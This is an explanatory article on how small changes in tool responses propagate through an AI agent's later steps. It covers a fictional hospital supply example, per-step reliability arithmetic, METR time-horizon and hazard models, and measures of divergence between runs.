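# How small changes in a tool's response affect the later steps of an AI agent

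## How one changed tool response reaches an agent's later steps

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, reads the response and chooses its next action until it has finished the task. The tool may be a database lookup, a web search, a file editor or an ordering system. Organisations use agents to write code, answer customers and manage records. One task can take from a handful of calls to several hundred.

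An agent's tools can change while its model stays the same. A supplier renames a field in an update, a service returns its data in a new layout, or a count is one higher or lower than it was an hour ago. Whoever runs the agent then has to judge whether the change matters, which is hard to tell from the response alone because any effect may only appear many steps later.

### A constructed example: the hospital supply agent

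In this fictional example, a hospital's supply agent works through 12 steps each morning. At step 1 it reads the reorder rule, which is to order saline when stock is below 50 units. At step 2 it calls a stock tool, which returns 52 units, so it orders nothing. At steps 3 to 9 it looks up seven other items, all of them well stocked. It reads the remaining budget at step 10, writes the day's stock report at step 11 and sends it to the ward manager at step 12.

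Now suppose that the response at step 2 had been slightly different:

- variant A returns 52 units, with the fields in another order;
- variant B returns 51 units;
- variant C returns 48 units.

Each variant is a perturbation, meaning a change to one input while everything else stays the same. The shelf holds 52 units in all three cases.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools. The model then generates either a request for a tool call or a final message, which ends the loop. If it requests a call, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

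Each old prompt is an exact prefix of the next one. Bolin explains that this lets the provider reuse earlier computation. The stock figure from step 2 is therefore still in the prompt, character for character, when the supply agent writes its report at step 11. But once the prompt grows past a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation so far. An odd value can then be lost, or it can survive in the new list after the original response is gone.

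Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, write the same loop as a formula. The history at step *t* is

h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_t),

where each *o* is something the agent received (a user's message or a tool response) and each *a* is an action it took. The model reads h_t and chooses a_t, the environment returns o_{t+1}, and both join the history:

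h_{t+1} = h_t ⊕ a_t ⊕ o_{t+1},

where ⊕ means "append". The model never has direct access to the true state of the environment, such as the contents of the stock database or the number of bags on the shelf. It has only the history. A trajectory is the full ordered record of one finished run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, define it as the opening prompt followed by everything the model generated and everything the tools returned, in order.

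### Why a fixed model can behave differently

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. A deployed agent's weights usually stay fixed between updates. Fixed weights guarantee the same behaviour only when the input is the same, and changing a tool response changes the input.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through the arithmetic. A model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For every candidate token *i* it computes a score z_i from the text so far, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

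p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

*T* is the temperature, which controls how spread out the probabilities are. In their toy case, a customer-support agent can look up an order, escalate the case, ask a question or deny the request. At T = 1, scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 for these actions give probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

Suppose, in the same case, that a slightly different order record raises the score for escalation from 1.35 to 1.85 and leaves the other scores unchanged. Escalation now has a probability of 0.29, and looking up the order is still the most likely action at 0.56. An agent that always takes the top-scoring token still looks up the order, but one that samples from the probabilities escalates in 29% of runs instead of 20%. If the score rises to 2.55 instead, escalation becomes the most likely action, at 0.46 against 0.43 for looking up the order,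 and the agent that takes the top-scoring token always escalates. The same small change can therefore have no effect, shift the odds or change the decision, depending on how close the alternatives were and how the agent picks its tokens.

Tools add variation of their own. Hydari and Iqbal write the response as a function of two things, the action and the current state of the environment: O = ℰ(A; E). The same stock query can return 52 at nine o'clock and 51 at ten. A fixed random seed can make the model's sampling repeatable, but it cannot hold a database row still. Abichandani and colleagues likewise note that small differences in tool output can split trajectories even when the model always takes its top-scoring token. (Runs also differ when nobody has changed anything, so a difference between two runs does not by itself show that a tool caused it.)

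### Three carriers of a change

A changed tool response can reach an agent's later steps as text in the history, as an altered state of the environment, or as a different path. A single change may reach them in all three ways.

A changed value stays in the prompt as text, and the model reads it again at every step. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, starts by testing this route alone. In one condition, a tool call succeeds but returns a wrong value of the right type and shape, such as a number moved by 20 to 60 percent. The underlying data stay correct, so a later call can contradict the wrong value, but agents do not always check. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) uses "silent ingestion" to mean accepting faulty data on first contact, before any retry. The paper traces invented answers back to that moment.

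Changed text can also affect an agent's written reasoning before any action looks different. *AgentDiff* (2026) compared changes of presentation with what it calls meaning-bearing rewrites, in 1,800 trajectories of one mid-sized open model, Qwen2.5-14B. Both kinds left the first step about equally similar to the original. From step 2 onward, the model's written reasoning drifted further from the original after meaning-bearing rewrites than after presentation changes, and the drift persisted. Someone who watched only the first action would have missed this effect, although the disturbance reached only 0.17 of a step deeper on average.

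**State.** Some actions change the environment, such as placing an order or editing a file. Once the supply agent has ordered saline, the budget is smaller and a delivery is on its way. A later budget query then returns a different figure, even though the budget tool is working correctly. Correcting the stock figure in the history does not cancel the order. These changes matter in practice because, as Bolin points out, a coding agent's main product is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine, rather than its closing message.

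**Path.** The agent calls a different tool, or takes more or fewer steps. From then on the two runs receive different responses, so each further call can add another difference. In an example from Bjarnason and colleagues, two runs of one model on the same software repair task generated identical reasoning for 93 tokens. At token 94, one run planned to search for a particular class, and the other planned to check the source code. The first run then searched a single file. It found the right file but put its patch in the wrong place and failed. The second run searched a whole directory, which led it to the correct spot. This split came from ordinary variation between runs, not from a changed tool response. If a changed response had caused it, the later steps would still follow the same pattern, with a different call leading to different responses and a different result. One selected example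 cannot show how often such a split changes the final result.

### Path divergence and outcome divergence

Two runs show path divergence when they take different steps, whether or not the results differ. They show outcome divergence when they differ in the final answer, the final state of the environment or the success of the task. The two can occur separately, and people who run agents tend to care about them for different reasons. For example, an auditor may need the same procedure every time, while a ward manager mostly needs the right amount of saline.

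In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score the consistency of an agent's outcomes and paths separately over repeated runs of the same task. For outcomes, they measure how consistently the agent succeeds or fails. For paths, they measure whether it uses the same mix of actions and whether it takes them in the same order. Agents were noticeably better at repeating the mix than the order. For example, an agent might look up gloves before syringes one day and after them the next, which is a harmless difference in path.

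An early split in the path is also weak evidence that the result will be wrong. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 100 tasks, measured how much the runs agreed on their actions at step 2, and tested whether this agreement predicted a correct majority answer. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction, the results for the four models ranged from 0.49 to 0.60.

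In the reverse case, which gets less attention, two runs make the same calls in the same order but end differently because one carries a wrong number through its text into the final report. A log that records only tool names would not show this difference.

### One-off and lasting changes

A one-off change, such as a stale cache entry or a brief network fault, affects only a single response. A lasting change affects every call from some date onward. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) studies lasting changes, which it calls "interface drift". The tool does the same job, but its parameters have new names, its description contains outdated examples, or similar-looking tools have been added alongside it. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) sketches a typical case, in which a code-hosting service moves to a new version of its interface, alters the response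 format and removes several fields. The agent is unchanged, but it starts to receive errors or misread the responses.

Calling the tool again helps after a one-off fault, because the second call returns the correct value. If the change is lasting, the second call returns the same unfamiliar response, and an agent that misreads it once may well misread it every time. In the supply example, a permanently renamed quantity field would affect all eight stock lookups instead of just one. However, a lasting change is easier for the operator to find, because it leaves the same trace in every run.

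Published tests do not always reproduce the change they resemble. Kraishan's "schema drift" condition rejects one call as if a parameter had been renamed, but later calls behave normally, whereas a real rename would persist. Rabanser and colleagues, by contrast, changed formats and parameter names across the whole tool interface. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* makes persistence a setting that the experimenter controls, so it can test both temporary and persistent changes.

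### What the three variants could do to steps 3 to 12

Variant A changes the text but not the information, so step 3 and everything after it will most likely stay the same. The closest published test made larger changes. On a simulated airline service desk, Rabanser and colleagues renamed the keys in tool responses, turned "14:00:00" into "2:00 PM", capitalized status values and wrapped the whole response in an extra layer. Most of the 15 models they tested, there and on a second benchmark, succeeded nearly as often as before. But their score is a ratio of success rates, so it can't be used to tell whether an agent took a longer route to the same result. Variant A could still do real harm. Suppose the agent writes a short script that takes the first number in the response. If the new order puts a pack size of 10 ahead of the stock count, the script reads the stock as 10 units and the agent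 orders saline.

Variant B changes the information but stays on the same side of the rule, so there is still no order and the agent probably makes the same ten remaining calls. The report at step 11 gives 51 instead of 52, which is an outcome divergence in the final answer but doesn't threaten the task's success. Suppose, though, that the report must also flag any item that will fall below 50 tomorrow, and the wards use two units a day. The agent should then flag the item if the count is 51, since 49 would be left, but not if it is 52. The difference would stay in the history for nine steps with no visible effect, then add a flag to the report at step 11.

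Variant C crosses the threshold. The path changes at once:

| Step | Response of 52 units | Response of 48 units |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Look up the second item | Look up the saline supplier |
| 4 | Look up the third item | Place an order |
| 5 to 9 | Look up the remaining five items | Look up items two to six |
| 10 | Read the budget | Look up the seventh item |
| 11 | Write the report | Look up the eighth item |
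| 12 | Send the report | Read the budget, now smaller |
| 13 and 14 | (finished) | Write and send the report |

The changed response affects this run through all three carriers: the figure 48 is in the history, the order has changed the budget, and the run is two steps longer. An agent that repeated the stock query before ordering would receive 52, drop the order and finish with the normal result one step late. After step 4, repeating the query helps only if the agent can also cancel the order. Nothing in the response prompts the agent to check, because 48 is a believable stock count. Kraishan found that agents react far more readily to an explicit error message than to a wrong value in the expected format.

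The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect on the agent's later steps. Variant C changes the figure by less than 8 percent, well below the smallest numerical change in Kraishan's experiment, yet it leads the agent to order. If the figure dropped from 520 units to 312, a 40 percent change, the agent still would not order. A divergence from yesterday's run is also not necessarily an error. If the shelf really held 48 units, the agent would be right to order.

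Some disturbances fade within a few calls. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) paired runs that contained one failed tool response with clean runs, and tracked a measure based on the model's token probabilities. The median shift was 0.085 nats per token (a nat is a unit of log-probability) at the first call after the failure, 0.028 at the second and 0.008 at the third. Responses that were merely inconsistent had almost no effect on the measure. However, the measure tracks the model's choice of words and calls, not the consequences of those calls, so the probabilities can return to normal while an order for saline remains placed.

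To test how a changed response affects later steps, one could restore the supply agent to the moment just after step 2 and continue it twice, once with the original response and once with a variant, keeping everything else the same. Over the remaining steps, the gap between the two runs may grow (compounding), shrink until the outcome is the same as with the original response (washing out), or stay near zero and then jump when one decision leads the agent to a different plan. The question is under which conditions each of these happens.

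## Estimating the effect of task length: per-step reliability arithmetic

Before running a test, an operator can roughly estimate how much task length matters, using the number of steps in a typical run, the chance that a step goes wrong and the chance that the agent corrects an error. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, leaves open whether any general theory can predict how reliable agents are over long tasks. Simple arithmetic can still show whether a change is worth investigating further.

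### Independent steps

Suppose a task takes *n* steps and the agent must get every one of them right. Each step succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened at the others. Two steps both succeed with probability p × p, three with p × p × p, and so on:

success = p^n.

| Chance that a step succeeds | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
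| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |
| Per-step rate needed for 50% success | 93.3% | 99.3% | 99.86% |

The last row comes from solving p^n = 0.5, which gives p = 0.5^(1/n). For long tasks, the error rate that leaves an even chance of success is roughly 0.69 divided by the number of steps. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes the 12-step supply round 89% of the time but fails most 100-step tasks.

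Using an average value of *p* can give a misleading success rate. Suppose an agent never errs on half of its tasks and errs at 2% of steps on the other half. The average error rate is 1%, for which the table gives a 37% success rate over 100 steps. The true success rate is 57%, because all the easy tasks succeed and 13% of the hard ones do. Differences in difficulty between tasks, discussed again below, account for much of the confusion about how agents fail over time.

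The formula combines many separate chances to fail and does not describe how one changed tool response affects later steps. Suppose a changed response at step 2 of the supply round raises the chance of failure at that step from 1% to 10%, and the other 11 steps stay at 1%. Success falls from 89% to 81%. In a 100-step task, the same change lowers success from 37% to 33%. In both cases the change multiplies the chance of success by 0.91, however many steps follow. The formula assumes that steps are independent, so nothing that happens at step 2 can make step 3 more likely to fail. The decline in the table therefore comes from new errors at later steps and not from a growing effect of the first error, although people often call it "compounding error".

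### LeCun's argument from exponential decay

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, popularized the formula in 2023 in talks about language models, where he applied it to tokens instead of agent steps. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which falls exponentially with length. LeCun concluded that models that write one token after another could not be made reliable without a major redesign.

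Critics replied that most tokens are easy and only a few involve a real decision, so *n* should count the decisions. At one error per 10,000 tokens, a 10,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being flawless. If only 500 of those tokens involve a decision, the chance of getting them all right at the same error rate is 95%. Critics also pointed out that a model can notice a mistake and correct it a few lines later. Another reply was that *e* is not fixed. If better models lower the error rate faster than users lengthen the tasks, the chance of success rises despite the exponential decay.

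Critics dispute the assumptions behind the algebra, not the algebra itself. The argument holds for errors that are never corrected, but agents have more chances to correct errors than a model writing a single answer, because their tools return error messages, test results and fresh readings.

### Adding repair

Let a step go wrong with probability *e*, and let the agent repair a share *r* of its errors before they do lasting damage. A step then leaves an unrepaired error with probability e(1 − r), so

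success = (1 − e(1 − r))^n.

If each step has a 1% chance of error (e = 0.01) and the agent repairs 80% of its errors (r = 0.8), its chance of completing a 100-step task is 0.998^100, or 82%. The chance is 61% if it repairs half of its errors and 37% if it repairs none. Raising the share of errors repaired from 80% to 90% helps exactly as much as halving the error rate, because either change halves the rate of unrepaired errors.

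An error counts as repaired only if the agent still reaches the right outcome, so noticing a mistaken order and apologising for it in the report doesn't count. The share of errors repaired, *r*, also varies with the kind of error. Suppose half of an agent's errors come with an error message and it repairs 95% of those, while the other half are believable wrong values and it repairs 20%. At one error per 100 steps, success over 100 steps is 65%, and the believable wrong values account for 94% of the unrepaired errors. These numbers are invented, but the gap between the two repair rates is consistent with Kraishan's finding that agents react more readily to explicit errors. An operator should therefore estimate *r* for the specific type of change rather than use an overall recovery rate.

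The same reasoning applies to a single changed response. If the change causes an error in 10% of runs and the agent repairs 80% of those errors, it makes 2% of otherwise successful runs fail.

### When one wrong step makes the next likelier to be wrong

The arithmetic so far assumes that an error at one step doesn't affect the next, but real errors cluster. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that a step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong after a wrong step than after a correct one.

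A two-state model adds this to the arithmetic. Each step is either correct or wrong, and the chance of an error depends only on the step before. Take a chance of 3.0% after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one, which is a ratio of 13.5. If a_k is the chance that step *k* is wrong, then

a_{k+1} = 0.030 + (0.404 − 0.030) × a_k.

Now compare two runs, one with an error forced at some step and one where that step was correct. The 0.030 is the same in both and cancels out. The gap between them therefore shrinks to 0.374 of its size at every step:

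| Steps after the forced error | Extra chance that the step is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37.4 percentage points |
| 2 | 14.0 |
| 3 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.7 |

The whole series sums to 0.374 / (1 − 0.374), or about 0.6, so one forced error leads on average to about 0.6 further wrong steps. On these numbers, an error makes the next step more than 13 times as likely to be wrong, but its effect fades quickly and is below one percentage point after five steps.

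This conclusion may be too pessimistic or too optimistic, first because runs differ. Imagine 100 runs in which no error ever causes another. In 90 easy runs each step has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, and in 10 hard runs the chance is 45%. Pooling all the steps gives an error rate of 41% after a wrong step and 3.1% after a correct one, almost the same as in the model above. This is because a wrong step usually belongs to a hard run, where the next step is likely to be wrong too. Forcing an error in one of these runs would add no further wrong steps, instead of the 0.6 predicted by the model above.

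Permanent errors create the opposite problem. The two-state model counts incorrect steps, but an agent can take many correct steps after an error it cannot undo. If the supply agent wrongly orders saline at step 4 and the supplier won't cancel the order, the model would show full recovery by step 9 even though the saline is still on its way.

### Bounds from imitation learning

Research on imitation learning had already worked out how much it matters whether a system can recover from a mistake. In imitation learning, a system learns to act by copying an expert, such as a human driver. During training it sees only the situations the expert gets into, so one mistake can put it in a situation it has never seen, where it is likely to make another.

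Suppose a system errs with probability ε in the situations an expert would meet, a task has *T* steps, and the loss at each step is between 0 and 1. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved that the system's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most εT². The bound grows with the square of *T* because a first mistake at step *t* can spoil that step and every later one, T − t + 1 in all. Summing over all possible positions of the first mistake gives about εT²/2 spoiled steps in the worst case. With ε = 0.001, doubling the task from 100 steps to 200 quadruples the number of spoiled steps, from about 5 to about 20.

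Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) then showed how training can keep the extra cost from growing with the square of task length. In their method, DAgger, the learner acts for itself, the expert marks what it should have done in the situations it reached, and the learner trains on those as well. The extra cost is then at most about *uεT*, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over afterwards. With *u* = 3, this limit grows in proportion to length, from 0.3 steps in a task of 100 steps to 0.6 in a task of 200. But where a mistake is irreversible, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the extra cost can again grow with the square of length, even with DAgger.

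These are upper limits, so actual damage may be far smaller. They also concern the total damage over a task, whereas p^n is the chance that nothing goes wrong. And developers don't train today's agents by imitation alone. But the distinction still applies between errors whose damage depends on how many steps remain and errors whose damage does not. Errors in the two-state model are of the second type, since each accounts for about 1.6 wrong steps in total wherever it occurs. An uncorrected stock figure that enters every later calculation is of the first type, so an operator should expect it to do more harm at step 2 than at step 10.

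### Ord's half-life model

Operators rarely know their agent's per-step error rate. Published measurements usually relate success to task length, measured as the time a skilled person would need. The best known come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs each agent several times on each task and fits a curve of success rate against human time. An agent's 50% horizon is the human time at which its curve passes through 50%, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions.

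Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that these curves follow the simplest law in survival analysis, the study of how long things last before they fail. The law is a constant hazard rate. In each minute of human work, an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing, however far it has come. Success then halves with every fixed stretch of task length, as with radioactive decay:

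success(t) = 2^(−t / T50),

where *t* is the length of the task and T50 is the 50% horizon, or half-life. If an agent succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, it should succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. This is p^n with minutes in place of steps.

Ord took the fit between this law and METR's data as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The second inference is weaker than the first, because the repair formula also falls exponentially with length, so we can't tell from a constant hazard whether an agent recovers. For example, an agent that errs at 1% of steps and repairs 80% of its errors produces the same curve as one that errs at 0.2% of steps and repairs none. Repair lengthens the first agent's half-life from 69 steps to 346 without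 changing the shape of its curve.

### The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons

The half-life model predicts that every agent's 80% horizon is ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.32 times its 50% horizon. Anyone can check this using the two published horizons for an agent.

| Agent and METR task suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (prediction) | any | | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, original suite | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
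| Claude Opus 4.5, original suite | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, newer suite | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |

Ord considered the first pair close enough, given the noise in the data. The second is hard to reconcile with the model. A half-life of 4 hours 49 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. It also implies a 94% success rate on 27-minute tasks, where METR's curve gives 80%. But the 50% horizon is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so one such pair would be weak evidence against the model.

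The newer suite gives a similar answer for a later model. According to METR (2026), it has 228 tasks instead of 170, and 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from a March post on modelling assumptions, in which METR (2026) also reported a mistake in its earlier curve fitting. The mistake had made all the curves slightly too shallow, which widens the gap between the two horizons. The Opus 4.6 pair dates from after the correction, and its ratio is still less than a third of the predicted one. (The 80% figure is worked back from a noise-adjusted value of 1 hour 16 minutes, which METR describes as 9% higher.)

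Part of the mismatch comes from the way METR draws the curve. Its formula for the 80% horizon is

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. Both horizons come from the same fitted curve, so failures on tasks of a minute or two can move them. Agents do occasionally fail very easy tasks. The curve leaves almost no room for such failures unless it becomes shallower, which pushes the 80% horizon down and the 50% horizon up. METR tested this by changing every result of Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered record was strictly better, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. The ratio rises from 0.10 to at least 0.22, which removes over half of the discrepancy.

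Human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Its rough correction for this noise gives Opus 4.6 horizons of 7 hours 38 minutes and 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of 0.17. The two corrections overlap, and METR warns against relying on the second. A minute of human work also does not represent the same difficulty at every task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 human minutes, then rises steadily. A constant chance of failure per human minute would not fit this pattern, even if agents failed at a constant rate per step.

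### Do agents fail less often as a task goes on?

A low ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon could mean that agents fail mostly near the start and tend to finish if they get past it. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter *k* to the half-life model. As the task goes on, the hazard stays constant if *k* is 1, falls if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. Hamilton found *k* below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. With *k* at 0.6, the 80% horizon would be 0.15 times the 50% horizon.

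Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026 and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate. He expected an unusually low *k* to explain the unusually wide gap between Opus 4.5's two horizons, and was puzzled that its *k* was similar to that of other models.

The curves cannot show whether agents overcome early trouble, because each task in METR's suite has only one length. A falling hazard would suggest that they do, which would be good news for someone judging a changed tool response, but a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Ord raised this problem in a footnote in 2025. Suppose the hazard is constant in every task, but half of the tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half have a half-life of 20 hours. The combined curve has a 50% horizon of just under 2 hours and an 80% horizon of 21 minutes, a ratio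 of 0.18. The hazard seems to fall only because the longer tasks that still succeed are nearly all of the easier kind.

METR's data show differences of this sort. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes falls within that range, even though its success rate on most of those tasks was either 0% or 100%.

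Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can produce METR's curve exactly, and so can tasks whose hazard rises. Every measured pair of horizons in the table meets this condition, apart from rounding in the first pair.

Zhao avoids this problem by looking at repeated runs of the same task. Under a constant hazard, doubling the length of a task squares its chance of success, so two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task of the same kind. This holds for easy and hard tasks alike, so it also holds for the average over them. The single task that succeeds as often as both shorter runs is more than twice as long if the hazard falls during a task, and less than twice as long if it rises.

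In METR's data, Zhao found no model whose 95% interval clearly indicated a falling hazard. The intervals indicated a rising hazard for all five leading models in the original suite. The evidence from the newer suite is less clear, because the results indicated a rising hazard for nine of ten leading models in the main analysis but for none when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on. The method also assumes that repeated runs of a task are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. The data can't confirm either assumption.

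Even a clearly rising hazard would have two possible explanations. Errors may compound within a run, or the difficulty of tasks for agents may grow faster than the time they take people. Zhao concludes that telling these apart requires testing the same task at several lengths. Zhao also suggests adding deliberate errors to distinguish recovery from self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors make further errors more likely.

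Extrapolating a published horizon to high reliability is unwise because the result depends heavily on the assumed curve. For Opus 4.6, a constant hazard and a half-life of 11 hours 59 minutes give a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, while METR's curve gives about 20 seconds. Ord notes that a Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's type of curve does, and that the data do not favour either.

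### A lasting change

The formula p^n suits a lasting change better than a one-off change, because a lasting change creates a new chance to fail at every call. Suppose a supplier renames a field, and each call to the tool now has a 2% chance of going wrong because of it. In a run with 20 such calls, the chance that all go right is 0.98^20, or 67%, so at least one call goes wrong in the other 33% of runs.

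| Calls to the changed tool in one run | Runs affected |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 8 | 15% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 100 | 87% |

The supply agent makes eight stock lookups each morning, so at this error rate a renamed quantity field would affect about 15% of mornings, or four or five in a 30-day month.

The calculation assumes that calls go wrong independently, which may not hold when the change is lasting. An agent that misreads the new field at its first call may repeat the misreading at the next 19. In the extreme case, the same 2% of runs go wrong at every call and the rest are unaffected. If no run has more than one error, 40% of runs are affected. An operator who knows only the 2% per-call error rate can therefore say that between 2% and 40% of runs are affected, and has to look at complete runs to narrow the range.

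An affected run can still succeed. If the agent repairs 80% of these errors, 8% of runs are left with an unrepaired error. The 80% repair rate is probably optimistic here, because repeating a call does not help when the change is lasting.

The 2% needs care because a small mistake in it can cause a large one in the estimate for a run of many calls. If an operator tries the changed tool 50 times and sees no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 5.8% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). At that rate, 70% of 20-call runs would contain at least one error.

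## Measuring how far two runs differ

The estimates above depend on error rates, which an operator can measure only after deciding what counts as a difference between two runs. Researchers have compared runs at levels ranging from single tokens to the success of the whole task. Fine measures detect nearly every difference, including many harmless ones, while coarse measures can miss a change in procedure that matters to an auditor. The operator also needs to know how much runs normally differ when nothing has been altered.

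### First differing token

The finest measure is the position of the first token at which two trajectories differ. Bjarnason and colleagues write it as

τ_div(i, j) = min{k : t_k^i ≠ t_k^j},

where t_k^i is token *k* of run *i*. For the two software repair runs described earlier, the value is 94. The measure is cheap, needs no judgement about meaning and gives the earliest point at which the runs part. But a change from "let me search" to "let me check" counts the same as a change from "order nothing" to "order 500 bags", and the measure gives no information about anything after the split.

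Finding the first token where two runs differ needs an adjustment when a tool response has changed. A trajectory includes the tool responses, so the first differing token would be in the altered part of the response. The tester should therefore start counting at the first token that the model generates afterwards. Bjarnason and colleagues limit their definitions to agents that keep their whole history. If an agent replaces a long history with a shorter version, as Codex does, the full record no longer shows what text the model received at each step.

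### Tool sequences and arguments

A coarser comparison looks only at tool calls, each of which consists of a tool name and its arguments (the values the agent passes to the tool). Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, scores the two parts separately. For the tool names of two runs,

tool sequence similarity = 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer sequence).

The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence of tool names into the other. A score of 1 means the two runs called the same tools in the same order.

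For the arguments, Yagubyan compares step 1 with step 1, step 2 with step 2 and so on, for as long as both runs last:

argument consistency at a step = (arguments in both calls) / (arguments in either call).

An argument counts as shared only if its name and value both match. Two calendar calls with the same title and date but different start times share two of the four distinct arguments between them, so they score 0.5. The overall score is the average over steps and pairs of runs.

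Yagubyan ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks (1,140 runs), such as finding a contact's address and sending an email. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the models. Tool sequence similarity averaged 0.87 and argument consistency averaged 0.69. Fewer than 5% of final messages matched word for word, even when the tool sequences were identical, so checking whether the final text matches exactly is of little use.

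Pairs of model and task whose tool sequence similarity was at least 0.90 gave correct results 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the rest. Argument consistency was not significantly related to correctness. Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is harmless, and recommends tool sequence similarity as a sign of reliability that requires no answer key.

The first conclusion holds for the tasks in the study, where many differences were like "Alice" versus "alice", but extending it to an ordering system would be risky. An order for 500 bags of saline uses the same tools in the same sequence as an order for 50, so tool sequence similarity is 1 and only one argument differs. The second conclusion comes from comparing combinations of model and task. A vague or difficult task can lower both consistency and correctness, so the result doesn't show that the one run in ten that differs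 from the rest is wrong. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, discussed earlier, found that agreement at step 2 was almost useless for predicting correct answers.

Yagubyan also found that 60% of first differences occurred within the first two steps, and suggested that a monitor could check only the first two calls. But the runs were short, averaging 1.9 calls on easy tasks and 3.0 on hard ones, so two steps made up most of a typical run. In the supply round, this monitor would stop checking just before variant C leads the agent to look up the supplier and order saline.

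### Step-by-step similarity and cascade depth

Tool calls leave out the agent's written reasoning. Zhang and Guo (2026), in *When Do LLM Agents Treat Surface Noise Differently from Semantic Noise?*, include it in AgentDiff, the method behind the finding on drifting reasoning in the first section. They use two measures on the steps of a run:

- step-by-step similarity, which compares the reasoning at step *k* of one run with the reasoning at step *k* of the other;
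- cascade depth, which starts at the first step that differs and counts how many consecutive steps after it match no later step of the original run.

Two steps match if their text is identical or, in a looser version, if their weighted word overlap exceeds a threshold. Cascade depth allows a match with any later step, so a run that makes a detour and then resumes the original sequence gets a low score. After variant C, the count would end soon after the order, when the agent returns to its item lookups, even though the order still stands. Step-by-step similarity can reveal a change in reasoning before any action changes, but it also falls when only the wording changes.

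Zhang and Guo rewrote the agent's initial question and left the tool responses alone. Rewordings paraphrased the whole question or swapped in synonyms. Presentation changes reordered parts of the question, altered its spacing and capitals, or inserted irrelevant text. None of the changes affected the correct answer. The main experiment tested ten models with two scaffolds (the program and instructions around the model) on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of questions that require several facts. Eight repeats, with a different model writing the rewrites, brought the total to 68 combinations.

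For each combination, Zhang and Guo calculated the share of rewritten questions whose final answer differed from the original. After they matched rewordings and presentation changes for the amount of text changed, rewordings altered the answer 19.7 percentage points more often. The gap was positive in 64 of the 68 combinations and about as large under three other measures of the amount of change.

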